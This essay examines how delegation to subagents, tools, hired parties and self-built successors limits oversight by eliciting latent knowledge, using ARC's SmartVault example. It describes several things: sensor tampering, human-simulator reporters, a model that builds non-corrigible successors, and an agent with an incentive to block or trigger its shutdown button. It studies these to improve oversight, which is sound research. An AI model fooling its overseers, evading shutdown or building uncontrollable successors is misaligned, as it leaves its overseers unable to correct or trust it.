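# Harms an AI system causes through subagents, tools and other parties without knowing it

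## What latent-knowledge oversight asks, and what delegation changes

Some proposals for overseeing AI systems depend on questioning them. People who cannot check a model's actions train it to report what it knows, including facts they cannot observe, and use its answers to decide whether to allow those actions. The answers can contain only what the model knows. But AI systems also delegate work to subagents (other model instances that each do part of the task), software tools, outside companies and people. When one of these causes a harm that the model did not foresee, the model can answer every question sincerely and its overseers will still not learn of the harm.

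The usual statement of the questioning problem comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report honestly what it has worked out internally and uses but does not state in its output. This information is the model's latent knowledge, and the training problem is known as ELK. A solution would make latent-knowledge oversight possible, which here means judging a model's actions by asking it questions that it must answer from its latent knowledge. The overseen model is the one that overseers can question in this way.

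### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. Its owners can watch the room through a camera but do not know how to operate the building's many devices against a skilled robber, so they leave that to an AI. The core of this AI is a predictor, a model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the AI carries them out. A search procedure tries many sequences, and the AI executes one whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

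Many of the sequences are too complicated for the owners to follow. One might replace the diamond with a convincing fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond whatever happens in the room. The predicted footage looks perfect in both cases. Extra cameras help only until the search finds a plan that fools all of them. A human inspector is in effect another sensor, and Christiano and colleagues worry about a system that incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

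If a plan replaces the diamond with a fake, the predictor can forecast the footage correctly only if its computation somehow takes the fake into account, so the information is already inside the system. They therefore propose adding a reporter, a part that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in plain language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the owners discard the plan without having to understand how the theft would have worked.

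Training the reporter on scenes so simple that people are sure of the right answer does not ensure that it will answer correctly in scenes people cannot judge, because two very different reporters would pass this training. Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor and the human each as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that influence it. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the owner's has a single variable for where the diamond is. A reporter called the direct translator finds the point at which the predictor places the diamond and converts it into the owner's terms. Another, the human simulator, uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person would conclude. In simple scenes both give the same answers and so get the same training score. When the footage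 is a perfect fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If the people who label the training scenes ever make a mistake, the human simulator scores better, because it copies the mistake.

No one has solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Christiano and colleagues considered a series of training strategies and found a possible failure in each. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since proved a limit on training that judges a model only by its behaviour. If such training does not favour some equally capable models over others, and the evaluator would make mistakes anywhere outside the training situations, it may produce a model that imitates the evaluator, even when all the feedback in training was correct. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets out a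 design in which the model must express its reasoning about unobserved things in explicit sentences, so that auditors can check whatever it can put into words. The paper says that ELK is still not fully resolved.

To see what delegation changes, however, it helps to grant the solution. Suppose that the SmartVault has the direct translator, and that it works.

### When a model counts as knowing something

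What the owners can then learn depends on what the predictor knows, so they need a way to test whether it knows something. Christiano and colleagues needed such a test because, to show that a training strategy could fail, they had to describe a model that gave a wrong answer despite knowing better. They offer seven informal criteria. Meeting all seven is strong evidence that the model knew, but they do not claim to define knowledge or treat the criteria as necessary conditions.

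Four of the criteria rule out misunderstanding. The question must concern something definite in the world, with observable effects that people roughly understand. The right answer must differ widely from the wrong one. The model must also understand how people use the relevant words, well enough to answer correctly wherever people can judge for themselves. The question of whether a diamond has been stolen easily meets all four. Christiano and colleagues give quickly swapping the diamond for a fake as a central example of undetectable robbery, and contrast it with replacing the diamond's atoms one by one over many years.

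The other criteria concern the model's workings, and they matter most here. The fact must affect which output gives the lowest training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Some feature of the model's computation must also track the fact reliably, and this tracking must be what lowers the loss. The feature must track the fact and lower the loss this way in the case in question, not only in other cases.

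These conditions hold when the SmartVault AI uses its own machinery to swap the diamond for a fake. The predictor's input includes the actions that lift the diamond off the pedestal. If the predictor did not represent the fake, it would predict an empty pedestal, which would not match the footage. Its computation must therefore represent the fake, and the direct translator can read that representation. Christiano and colleagues hold that ELK carries over almost word for word from video predictors to any system that was trained to reduce a loss and has acquired knowledge useful for doing so.

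### The hired guard

In a variant of this plan, the SmartVault AI hires an outside security firm. The firm's own AI agent accepts the job and assigns a guard. The SmartVault AI is a delegator, the party that hands over a task, and the firm's agent and the guard are its delegates. They form a delegation chain, a series of delegates in which each may hand part of the work to another. On the first night, the guard steals the diamond and leaves a perfect fake in its place.

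Before approving the plan, the owners ask whether the diamond will still be on the pedestal in the morning. The predictor's inputs, which include the firm's good record and the terms of the contract, all indicate that it will. The direct translator therefore reports that the diamond is safe. The next morning the diamond is gone, but the camera shows what looks like a diamond, so even the predicted footage is accurate. The answer was wrong although the owners asked the right question and the reporter translated the prediction faithfully.

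In the original example, a correct forecast of the footage was a sign of hidden knowledge because the predictor could not have made it without that knowledge. Here the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond because its model of the world has the diamond in the room. That belief is false, but the forecast is still correct because the fake and the stone produce the same footage. For the same reason, foreseeing the swap would not have improved the predictor's score. An honest guard and a thief also give it the same input (the same order, the same payment, the same reply from the firm's agent), so no feature of its computation can distinguish the night of the theft from any other. If the fake looked dull on camera, training would favour predictors that anticipate thieving guards to some extent, but the predictor would still lack the evidence to identify this guard as a thief. How well a model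 can predict its delegates in general is a separate question.

Friedl and colleagues have exact terms for what has happened. An answer is truthful if it is true. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent itself considers most probable. Write Y for the location of the diamond. The answer y is honest if

Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes)

for every alternative ŷ, where the probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world. Suppose the predictor puts the chance that the diamond stays in place at 99%. "Safe" is then the honest answer for every hire of this kind, and if the estimate is accurate, about one hire in a hundred ends with an honest answer and a missing stone. A reporter that stated the probability would tell the owners more. But it would state the same 99% on the night of the theft as on all the others.

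Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent is truthful whenever it is honest, provided it is in a position to guess the fact correctly. Delegation can make that condition fail, and then more capability does not help. Their treatment of the word "latent" shows why, since a fact is always latent for somebody. Astronomers had inferred Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet stayed latent for all of them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. In ELK the facts are latent for the people who ask the questions, and the model may or may not be better placed to know them. The guard's swap is latent for both the owners and the SmartVault AI, because only the guard observes it.

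The original report allows for this. In one of its strategies, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then labels what really happened. Christiano and colleagues note that the operator will sometimes find a trick that also fools the predictor, and that the direct translator then answers wrongly too. In an appendix on manipulation, they add that an AI unaware that an adversary could exist cannot defend anyone against one. They think the AI is more likely to be able to reason about an adversary in general terms without foreseeing particular moves. In the vault example, the reporter would then be able to warn that guards sometimes steal, but not that a particular guard will.

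Participants in the discussion below ARC's announcement of the report also considered delegation. One argued that a model that doesn't distinguish a tampered state from the real one has no latent knowledge of the difference. Another replied that the model does know, because it caused the tampering and reasoned about it to predict the result. They also discussed an AI that delegates to a second AI, which helps carry out the tampering. One participant conceded that this makes elicitation harder, but said it also gives researchers more to work with, because the first AI has to reason about the second one's reasoning. In the hired guard case, only the first of the reply's two grounds for ascribing knowledge applies, because the SmartVault AI caused the swap by hiring the guard but did not reason about a swap.

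A model's ignorance leaves the diamond at risk, because the guard knows what the model does not. A commenter on *Is ELK enough?*, an essay about predictors that lose track of the diamond, points out that a model can give false answers about things it does not know but cannot use those things to turn on its overseers. That is correct for the overseen model, and it is a real benefit of solving ELK. Searching for plans may increase the risk to the diamond. Another participant in that discussion asked whether selection among plans might exploit errors in the predictor's own understanding, even with a sound reporter. If the AI compares thousands of plans and keeps those that the reporter calls safe, the plans it keeps will include some about which the predictor is wrongly confident.

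### Four places where knowledge of a harm can lie

Whether questioning would have revealed a harm depends on who knew about it. The delegator may have known, only a delegate may have known, several parties may each have known part of it, or no one may have known. Each case in the later sections falls into one of these four categories.

The delegator has the relevant knowledge if, for example, its predictor has worked out from old court records that this firm's guards steal, but the plan still ranks highly because the footage will look fine. An honest reporter would answer that the diamond will be gone. ELK was meant for this situation, including cases where the AI is dishonest. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke and Bhatnagar, 2026) trains models on a task of finding software vulnerabilities to withhold solutions when they judge that the overseer does not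 know the answer, and to cooperate otherwise. Among other properties, the paper requires such a model to keep its advantage in knowledge over the overseer, since otherwise there would be nothing to elicit. The SmartVault AI that hired the guard has no such advantage, and because its report is sincere, even a perfect lie detector would not flag it.

In the story of the theft, only delegates know what happened. The guard knows because he is the thief, and the firm's agent may know too. Questioning the SmartVault AI therefore cannot reveal the theft. Questioning the guard might, if the owners can reach him and have some way to get an honest answer.

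The knowledge can be spread over several parties even if there is no thief. Suppose the guard follows the firm's rules and moves the diamond to a grey crate while cleaners work in the room, leaving a glass copy on the pedestal. A waste contractor has instructions to take all grey crates to the landfill at five in the morning. The guard does not know about the collection and the contractor does not know what is in the crate, so each could truthfully deny knowing of any danger to the diamond. This is jointly held knowledge, meaning facts that imply a harm only when someone puts them together.

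Sometimes nobody has the relevant knowledge. The guard locks the diamond in a safe for the night, and a wiring fault that nobody has discovered starts a fire inside it. Pooling and comparing honest answers from every party would not have revealed the fault, because elicitation only draws out what somebody already knows. Inspecting the safe might have revealed it, since an inspection can find out something new.

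Whether anyone knows about a harm can also depend on when they are asked. Latent-knowledge oversight involves questioning the AI before it acts, while the owners can still reject its plan. If the owners approve hiring the guard at noon, and he first thinks of stealing the diamond at midnight, nobody has a planned theft to report at noon. Even an honest interview with the guard at that time would have revealed no plan to steal.

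## A model that builds or runs another model

The SmartVault AI used a guard that already existed, but a model can also create its own delegate. To work out what the camera will show, the predictor may train a smaller model, or write a program and run it. This helper may then contain the information the owners need, while the predictor uses only the helper's output. Christiano and colleagues discuss this possibility in "ELK for learned optimizers", an appendix to the 2021 report. A learned optimizer is a trained model that runs a search or a learning process. The appendix concerns learned optimizers that produce new models, which may be as opaque as the original. Ordinary reasoning inside the predictor, such as a chain of logical deductions, needs no special treatment, because a direct translator could learn to read the steps.

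Christiano and colleagues had very little idea how hard this part of ELK would be. They thought it might be straightforward for anyone who had solved the problem for simpler predictors, or it might contain most of the difficulty. They put it aside until they had made more progress on the simpler case.

### Why each inner model needs its own reporter

In the appendix's example, a predictor that has learned what kinds of objects exist trains a special-purpose model to simulate their interactions more quickly. Suppose a robber brings a device of springs and mirrors into the vault. Simulating it part by part would take too long, so the predictor trains a small model of the device. This inner model predicts that a spring will throw the diamond behind a mirror and that the camera will then record the reflection of a glass copy. It passes the predictor a picture of a diamond on a pedestal.

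Over a long training process, the direct translator learned where the predictor's own computation stores the diamond's position. The inner model stores it in a code that did not exist until the predictor encountered this device. The predictor will train another inner model with another code for the next device, so a translation that works for one may be useless for the other. Each time, the system has to solve a small ELK problem. It must learn an inner reporter that translates between the new model and human terms, and combine the reporter's answers with the predictor's other knowledge.

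Christiano and colleagues do not think the extra computation rules this out. The predictor is already solving a learning problem for every input, and if learning a reporter takes little longer than learning a model, the extra work will not slow it down much. But people cannot label examples every time the predictor trains a helper. If the method for solving ELK needs human effort, the outer reporter must learn enough about people to work without their help.

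The outer reporter could learn to solve these small problems if its training reliably favoured honest answers. Developers would train it by gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its loss, and would add whatever further measures a solution to ELK requires. But the outer reporter might learn to use gradient descent on the inner model without those measures. It would then produce another human simulator, an inner reporter that says what a person would believe, and pass on its answer. Christiano and colleagues call this the meta-human-simulator. It scores well on every scene that people can judge, but reports that the diamond is safe when the robber's device has thrown it behind the mirror. They ask why a model would learn a better method. Researchers choose ELK methods over plain gradient descent because they want honest answers, but the model is trained only to reduce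 its loss.

The owners could therefore get a wrong answer about the diamond even if their reporter translates all the predictor's own variables correctly. Unlike the guard's theft, this harm is represented inside the system they are questioning, so better elicitation could reveal it if the elicitation reached the inner model.

### How a scratchpad makes two problems out of one

A predictor may also contain an inner model that it uses to plan its own reasoning. Christiano and colleagues imagine giving the predictor a "cognitive scratchspace", such as pen and paper or an external calculating device. The inner model predicts which steps in the scratchspace will lead to an accurate forecast, and the predictor carries them out. To find out what information such a system has, its owners need answers drawn from the inner model.

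One planned step might be to run an algorithm that learns on its own. The inner model can predict that the algorithm will work well without knowing what it will find, just as a person can trust a calculator without knowing the product in advance. An honest report from the inner model would explain why it chose the algorithm, but only a report from the algorithm would reveal that the diamond is behind the mirror. Because the knowledge is now in two places, the original ELK problem has become two smaller ones, and each may split again if the algorithm builds a model of its own. Christiano and colleagues expect a realistic AI to contain many such inner models with no clear boundaries between them, but they see no particular reason to think that this makes the problem impossible.

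### Three ways to reach the inner model

Christiano and colleagues suggest three responses. One, which they call imitative generalization, is to train the system to give people information they can use to make better judgements. For the predictor that trains its own helpers, this information would identify the inner learning process. People could then apply ELK directly to the inner model, use the results to label scenes they could not otherwise judge, and train the outer reporter on those labels. In the mirror example, the correct label would be "no", so training would penalize a reporter that answered "yes" by imitating what people conclude from the footage alone.

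This would remove the human simulator's main advantage, but it depends on finding the inner models, which are not labelled. Christiano and colleagues hope that identifying one is easier than training a good reporter for it, since the second task includes the first. But if the search misses a few inner models, people will confidently label some scenes wrongly, and wrong labels favour the human simulator. For the scratchpad case, the proposal is to learn the inner model directly, in a form that people can use. That model should be simpler than the whole predictor, which has to contain it. People with AI assistance would also have to use it as effectively as the predictor did, or developers would have to accept worse predictions in return for access to it.

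Another response is to ask the system for a certificate, meaning evidence that its answer is good. A solution to ELK might rest on a rule such as "among the functions that answer a broad range of questions well, the fastest one is honest". If that rule were sound, people would have a reason to trust an answer that came from the fastest such function. The system could run the same kind of search on its inner model and present the result as evidence. Christiano and colleagues consider this plausible but see huge uncertainties in it.

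Such a certificate can be no better than the rule behind it. In early 2022 ARC held a contest for solutions to ELK. ARC's *ELK prize results* repeatedly uses the counterexample that a human simulator might be both simpler and faster than a direct translator. If that is true of the inner model, the search for the fastest reporter will find the human simulator, and the certificate will correctly state that it is the fastest. The owners would also need some assurance that the system had carried out the search and had the right answers to the questions it used to test candidates.

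The last response is to add nothing for inner models and hope that the method used on the outer model also works on them. Christiano and colleagues call such a method reflective. Their example is a rule that makes the reporter rely on the earliest relevant steps of the predictor's computation, because the position of the diamond should come before the image it produces. The same rule might lead an inner reporter to rely on the earliest steps of the inner model. They do not find this particularly plausible, because finding the inner reporter takes far more computation than using it to answer one question. A rule applied to the whole computation would presumably have little influence on the small part in which the inner reporter answers.

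Christiano and colleagues are also sceptical of doing nothing about a predictor that plans its thinking on a scratchpad. A powerful model can probably recognize whether an input could have appeared in its training. If it reasons about how to achieve a low loss, it may behave very differently on inputs that could not have appeared there, since its behaviour on them doesn't affect the loss. Undetectable thefts are such inputs for the reporter, because nobody can label them. They still take reflectiveness seriously as a sign of a good method, but judge a method mainly by how well it handles the simpler predictor.

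### When the model designs a new kind of AI

All three responses assume that the inner model resembles the outer one closely enough for similar methods to work. This assumption may not hold in the case described in footnote 90 of the report, where a learned optimizer designs a new AI and runs it on a computational aid. The new AI might have little in common with machine learning, and the learned optimizer would then have its own problem of aligning a kind of system that nobody has studied.

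Christiano and colleagues leave this problem to future people and AIs. They expect more effective ways of building AI to eventually replace current ones, and they want whoever is working then to be in a good position to align the AI that results. They ask only whether the present model is adequately motivated to try to solve alignment for any new algorithms it develops. They believe imitative generalization would clearly meet this standard, but are unsure whether certificates or doing nothing would.

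Dividing the work this way is sensible for a research programme, but it leaves a gap in oversight. A model can be fully motivated to build an honest successor and still fail. If it does not notice the failure, it has no latent knowledge of it and will sincerely report that the successor is honest.

### Making shutdown carry over

Before ELK was named, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) considered what an AI should pass on to its successors. In *Corrigibility*, they call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. On their account, a corrigible system may create new agents only if those agents are also corrigible. They studied a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. One requirement is that the agent's goals give it a reason to build subagents and successors only in so far as those also obey shutdown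 commands.

In their model, the agent takes an action a₁, observes whether the programmers press the button, and takes a final action. The programmers supply a utility function U_N for normal work, which may be flawed, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. If shutdown is worth too little, the agent has a reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button. If it is worth too much, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed. A technique called utility indifference tries to remove both incentives with a correction term f:

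U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody presses it

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

Here E is the expected value given the first action. When the agent calculates its expected utility if somebody presses the button, the U_S terms cancel, leaving E[U_N | not pressed; a₁]. It expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button, so it has no reason to give up any utility to change the chance of a press.

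The same cancellation removes any concern the agent has for what it builds. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is about to write software to control heavy machinery on a construction site. Suppose that software which stops the machines on command gives an expected U_N of 99 if nobody presses the button and an expected U_S of 0 if somebody does. Software that ignores the button takes slightly less work to write, so it gives 100 if nobody presses the button, but a disaster worth −1,000,000 if somebody does. The correction f is 99 for the safe program and 1,000,100 for the dangerous one. With it, the agent expects 99 from the safe program and 100 from the dangerous one whether or not the button is pressed, so it writes the dangerous one. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however large the loss.

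Two obvious fixes create new problems. If the programmers penalise the agent for building agents without shutdown buttons, it has a reason to look for designs that the penalty doesn't cover. If they require it to put passing on its shutdown behaviour above everything else, it may use a lot of resources repeatedly checking that the machines it builds will stop. Soares and colleagues leave open how much time and effort an agent should spend on preserving its shutdown behaviour.

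### Could honesty carry over in the same way?

An equivalent rule for honesty would let a model build or start another only if people could question the new model and get honest answers. The indifferent agent and the meta-human-simulator show the same obstacle to this rule. The agent gains nothing from a stop function in the machines it builds, so it will leave one out if including it has even a trivial downside. The outer reporter gains nothing from an honest inner reporter in scenes that nobody can check, so training gives it no reason to use a method that takes more computation. In both cases the developers rewarded the first system for its own performance and hoped that whatever it built would also have the desired property.

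Developers could instead reward the builder when its product has the property, but this is harder for honesty than for shutdown. Programmers can press a button and see whether a crane stops. That test is imperfect, since a capable machine might obey only during drills, and Soares and colleagues point out that safe shutdown is hard to define (a machine that stops instantly may endanger people nearby). For honesty, tests on cases people can check can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, so rewarding a builder for products that seem honest may teach it to produce good human simulators. To do better, the builder would need a solution to ELK that works on the systems it builds, and a reason to use it despite the drawbacks.

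One family of entries in ARC's contest tried to supply such a reason by making honesty useful. The predictor would hand part of its work to another AI that reasons with a human's model of the world. The predictor would describe the situation in human terms and use the helper's conclusions in its forecast. An honest description was meant to save the predictor the most effort, because a predictor that simulated human beliefs would have to do all the helper's work itself before describing anything.

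ARC found a counterexample. The predictor could describe an imaginary world containing a computer that runs a calculation the predictor needs, and whose output determines what happens next. The helper would then do the calculation to predict that world. The predictor would get its result from a description that had almost nothing to do with the vault. Needing a helper's work is therefore not enough to make a model honest with the helper, and the helper's sincere report would describe the imaginary world instead of the vault.

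If honesty did carry over to the new model, the owners could get information that only it had, but they would have to question it as well as its builder.

### When the new system runs outside

A new system that runs separately is easier to find than an inner model, which has to be picked out from the predictor's other computations. The separate system has its own files, which the owners can keep if it runs on their equipment. But the overseen model's reporter no longer has access to what the new system is computing. In the mirror example, the inner model's code was difficult to translate, but the owners could inspect the computation that contained it. If the SmartVault AI trains a separate guard-robot controller and sends it to another company's servers, neither the owners nor the SmartVault AI may be able to see its internal state. The controller may also keep running after the owners have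 shut the SmartVault AI down.

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, raised this case against ARC's later plans in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). Suppose an AI that protects a diamond in a vault may design a new AI or hire people. Matolcsi argued that it is very dangerous to explain the outcome by saying that they pursue the goal the first AI gave them, because that explanation does not distinguish protecting the diamond from making it look protected. In 2026 someone who had returned to ARC, apparently Christiano, agreed and replied that both the owners and the AI that built the new AI will be uncertain whether it is aligned. According to the reply, ARC's position is that an aligned AI may fail to align the systems it builds, just as it may fail at any other challenge. ARC hopes to give automated researchers good techniques, just as it tries to help human researchers.

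This is close to footnote 90 but more explicit about failure. The reply treats the builder's uncertainty as normal. An honest builder would report that uncertainty, and the owners could examine the new system before letting the builder run it.

### ARC's work since 2021

The published results of the contest barely cover learned optimizers. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. None of the main families of proposals, which cover about 90% of the entries, solves the recursion. ARC raised the problem in a remark about training reporters in realistic simulations, where developers know the truth and can label it. Machine learning might eventually provide such simulations, it noted, but ELK would then be hard for the learned simulators.

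ARC then changed its approach to ELK. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Christiano, 2022) proposed using the mechanism that produces a prediction inside the model to distinguish a diamond that stays in the vault from one that only appears to stay. This requires an explanation of the model's normal predictions, so that people can tell when a prediction has a different cause. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* suggests searching for the explanation while training the model, in the hope that finding it takes no more computation than finding and running the model.

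That essay also considers structures that appear only while a model is running, as the predictor's helpers do. Its example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The rules might fit into 200 bits, while the explanation of some regularity might be a moving pattern of 250 cells. A search that used only as much computation as learning the rules would not find the pattern. But if the pattern often arises by chance during a simulation, a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should find it too. The same argument might apply to a helper that the predictor trains while making a forecast, though ARC had no proof that explanations can be found with a practical amount of computation even in general.

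The essay also describes a worse possibility, in which no efficient method can distinguish actions that keep people safe from actions that tamper with the sensors, even given perfect labels. In that case, ARC writes, the model would in a deep sense not "know" that it was tampering, and there would be no such knowledge to elicit. ARC had neither a strong argument against this possibility nor a convincing example of it.

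ARC had mostly set aside mechanistic anomaly detection by 2026, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the programme. ARC now wants to monitor training, record structure as it forms in the model, and use the record to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimate. The definition of catastrophe includes indirect harms, such as sabotaging the training of a newer model that later attempts a coup. The method could therefore apply to a model that deliberately builds a dangerous successor. It may not work for a model that builds one by mistake, because the cause of the harm may lie in the successor's workings rather than the model's own.

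The account also explains why inspecting the successor afterwards may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no observer with realistic computing power can learn more from the code than from the program's inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a model's weights in this way, analysing the finished model would be hopeless, so ARC wants to watch the structure form during training. For a successor, the owners would have to watch the training that the overseen model carries out as well as the training that produced it.

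In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, back as executive director, says the programme rests on two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, and gives less than an even chance that finding such explanations is not much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

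Even if ARC's plan fully succeeded, it would explain step by step only the overseen model's own computation. ARC plans to learn facts about the model's environment from data, such as the fact that a calculator gives accurate results. The researcher justifies this difference on the grounds that gradient descent may have shaped a model to fool people, whereas nothing has shaped nature to do so. That assumption is fair for a calculator, but when the model relies on another trained AI, that AI's training may also have rewarded looking good, so its past successes are weaker evidence of what it will do next.

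## A model that has to predict the agents it relies on

A model can report honestly on the agents it relies on only as far as it can predict them. Christiano and colleagues discussed this kind of prediction in the 2021 report's appendix on what they call indirect normativity, which means directing a powerful AI over the long term by relying on the judgement of future people.

The proposal aims only for narrow ELK, which covers questions that people already understand and that would have a clear answer for anyone who knew what was happening. For example, people could ask whether they will be alive and fed tomorrow. They may lack the concepts to understand an answer about whether a civilisation a thousand years from now will be a good one, so asking that would not be useful.

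Christiano and colleagues therefore ask people to judge only the near future. Suppose an AI is deciding whether to lock a door tonight. Its user asks what would happen over the next 24 hours if the door were locked or left unlocked, and learns that one of her possible future selves will miss a meal. She then picks the future person, H₁, whom she would most trust to make the next decision. This is usually herself a day later. The AI predicts whom H₁ would pick, then whom that person, H₂, would pick, and so on through a long series. It then takes the action it predicts the last person in the series would like best.

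Only the user actually makes a choice, and the AI predicts all the later ones. The AI depends on its predictions here as it did with the guard in the SmartVault, although these delegates receive authority to judge rather than a job. If each person in the series makes a small mistake in choosing the next, the series may lead to a bad outcome. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because people without AI also leave their decisions to their future selves. They separate the people who judge a future from those who live in it, so that the AI cannot improve a plan's score by manipulating that future's inhabitants into being satisfied.

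### The argument from an unaligned competitor

Christiano and colleagues argue that predicting such a long series is closely analogous to a problem that an unaligned AI has to solve when it competes for influence. The unaligned AI must work out how the resources it gathers now will help future copies of itself, which will gather more resources for later copies. An aligned AI of equal ability should be able to reason through a series of people in the same way, and its only extra work is to understand what those people want in the short term. It has to keep them safe and gather resources that they can use once they have decided what they want, but it doesn't have to predict their opinions in detail. If no AI can plan that far ahead, the aligned one is not at a disadvantage for being unable to.

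The argument relies partly on an idea from *The strategy-stealing assumption*, which Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2019) had published two years earlier. He supposed that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that gains similar influence. Wei Dai objected in the comments that an AI which respects its users' preferences will also respect their mistakes, including their failure to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answered that he meant the preferences people would have on reflection, and that the deployed AI would learn the value of resources from an even smarter AI. But he added that the assumption could also fail if people hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

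The comparison with a competitor is persuasive when the delegates' conduct affects the competitor's own goal. A competitor whose goal is to build factories will end up with fewer of them if it predicts badly whether the builders it hires will finish the work. But suppose some builders dump solvent in a river and nobody ever traces it to them. The competitor gets the same factory whether or not it foresees the dumping, so competition gives it no reason to learn which builders do this. An aligned AI that only matched the competitor's knowledge would not know which builders do it either.

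The aligned AI has a reason to care about the river because people drink from it. It could study the builders more closely than its competitor does, but the argument does not count this as extra work. An AI can know that people do not want solvent in their water without knowing what a particular builder does with the waste. The difference between the aligned AI and its competitor is smaller for side effects that lead to lawsuits or retaliation, since those would harm the competitor too.

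The two AIs also have different agents to predict. The competitor's series consists of copies of itself, so it can predict a copy partly by working out what it would do in the same position. That shortcut does not work for a security guard, and it may not work for a model that another company trained.

### What another agent could have done

Christiano and colleagues admit two difficulties that matter for delegation. One arises from their attempt to handle manipulation that people would not notice. In their example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world shows someone a carefully chosen ten-second advertisement. Five years later, the viewer decides to devote his resources to making paperclips, and he approves of the decision. Questions about the day after the advertisement would have revealed nothing wrong.

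One tentative solution is to compare many possible worlds that would have looked equally good to the viewer beforehand. He had no strong preference about which advertisement to watch, and after watching almost any other, he would have thought the paperclip plan was a bad idea. The AI can therefore discount the one future self who likes the plan, even if nobody understands how the advertisement worked.

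To make this comparison, the AI must know what would have happened otherwise. This is relatively easy when the alternatives are its own actions, because it may already have predicted their results while choosing among them. It is much harder when another agent is choosing, because the AI has to work out what options that agent had and what each would have led to. Christiano and colleagues think it fairly plausible that this will remain an open problem even for people who have solved narrow ELK.

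To forecast the footage, the predictor only has to work out which route the hired guard will patrol. Owners who suspect that an accomplice chose the route would want to know what would have happened to the diamond on the other routes, which the predictor may never have considered. Comparing the actual outcome with the alternatives can also mislead. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that considers many possible atmospheres, most of which would slowly drive people mad. If it treated the most common outcome as the normal one, it would discount the judgement of the sane. Similarly, if most of the available guards were thieves, the honest one would look like the anomaly.

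Narrow ELK also cannot distinguish noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people do not understand. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with two questions that Alice asks Bob. When she asks for a random number between one and ten, he answers "seven". Even if tiny machines in his brain influenced the choice, "chance" would still be an acceptable explanation, because people treat the detailed chemistry of neurons as random anyway. When she asks for the capital of France, he answers "Paris". If a machine in his brain produced that answer, "he learned it at school" would be the wrong explanation, because people understand what it means and it is false.

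Suppose an accomplice influences the guard to turn left in a corridor, in a way no person could follow, as part of a plan to steal the diamond next year. If the owners ask why the guard turned left, the reporter may answer "chance" even if the predictor has worked out the whole plan. But it must answer "yes" if they ask whether someone will steal the diamond next year. Owners can therefore learn more by asking about outcomes than about causes, provided they ask about a long enough period and can describe the harm.

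### Drawing the problem as a causal diagram

Friedl and colleagues define ELK formally with causal influence diagrams, which lets us check whether the definition covers other agents. In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects. Chance variables describe the environment, a decision variable represents the agent's choice, and a utility variable gives the score that training rewards. The arrows into the decision come from the variables the agent observes when it chooses, and all other variables are latent for it at that point.

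The main example is an AI that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine influences the measurements, but neither the AI nor its developers observe it. The diagram has no arrow from sunshine to utility because developers cannot directly reward an answer for matching something they do not see.

In this framework, a question is about one variable, and an answer gives a value for it. Developers choose a training strategy, which consists of a training objective that depends only on what they can observe, a way of collecting data, and an algorithm. ELK is the problem of finding a strategy that produces an agent that can answer such questions, answers them honestly by giving its best guess, and remains optimal at its original task however the environment shifts.

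The diagram can represent another agent's behaviour as a chance variable. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who relies on linesmen to tell him whether a player is offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time, and when they are wrong, the referee makes an honest mistake that nobody in his position could have avoided. A second referee has linesmen who are always right, but he believes they were bribed and overrules a correct call. His mistake is also honest, but he would have avoided it if he had understood his linesmen better. The SmartVault AI is like the first referee. The definition covers the question "Will the guard take the diamond?" as long as both the true diagram and the AI's own model contain a variable for it.

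Whether a capable AI will have learned about the guard is a separate matter. For this, Friedl and colleagues use a theorem from Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, which shows that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. The proof works by finding the point at which a change in the environment alters the agent's best choice. As a simple illustration, let an agent bet on whether a diamond is in a room, and let it score 1 for being right. An experimenter announces that she will remove the diamond with probability q and otherwise leave the room alone. If the diamond would stay in an undisturbed room 98% of the time, the best bet changes from "there" to "gone" when

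0.98 × (1 − q) = 0.5

so q is about 0.49. By finding the value of q at which the agent changes its bet, the experimenter can calculate the 98% that the agent must have learned.

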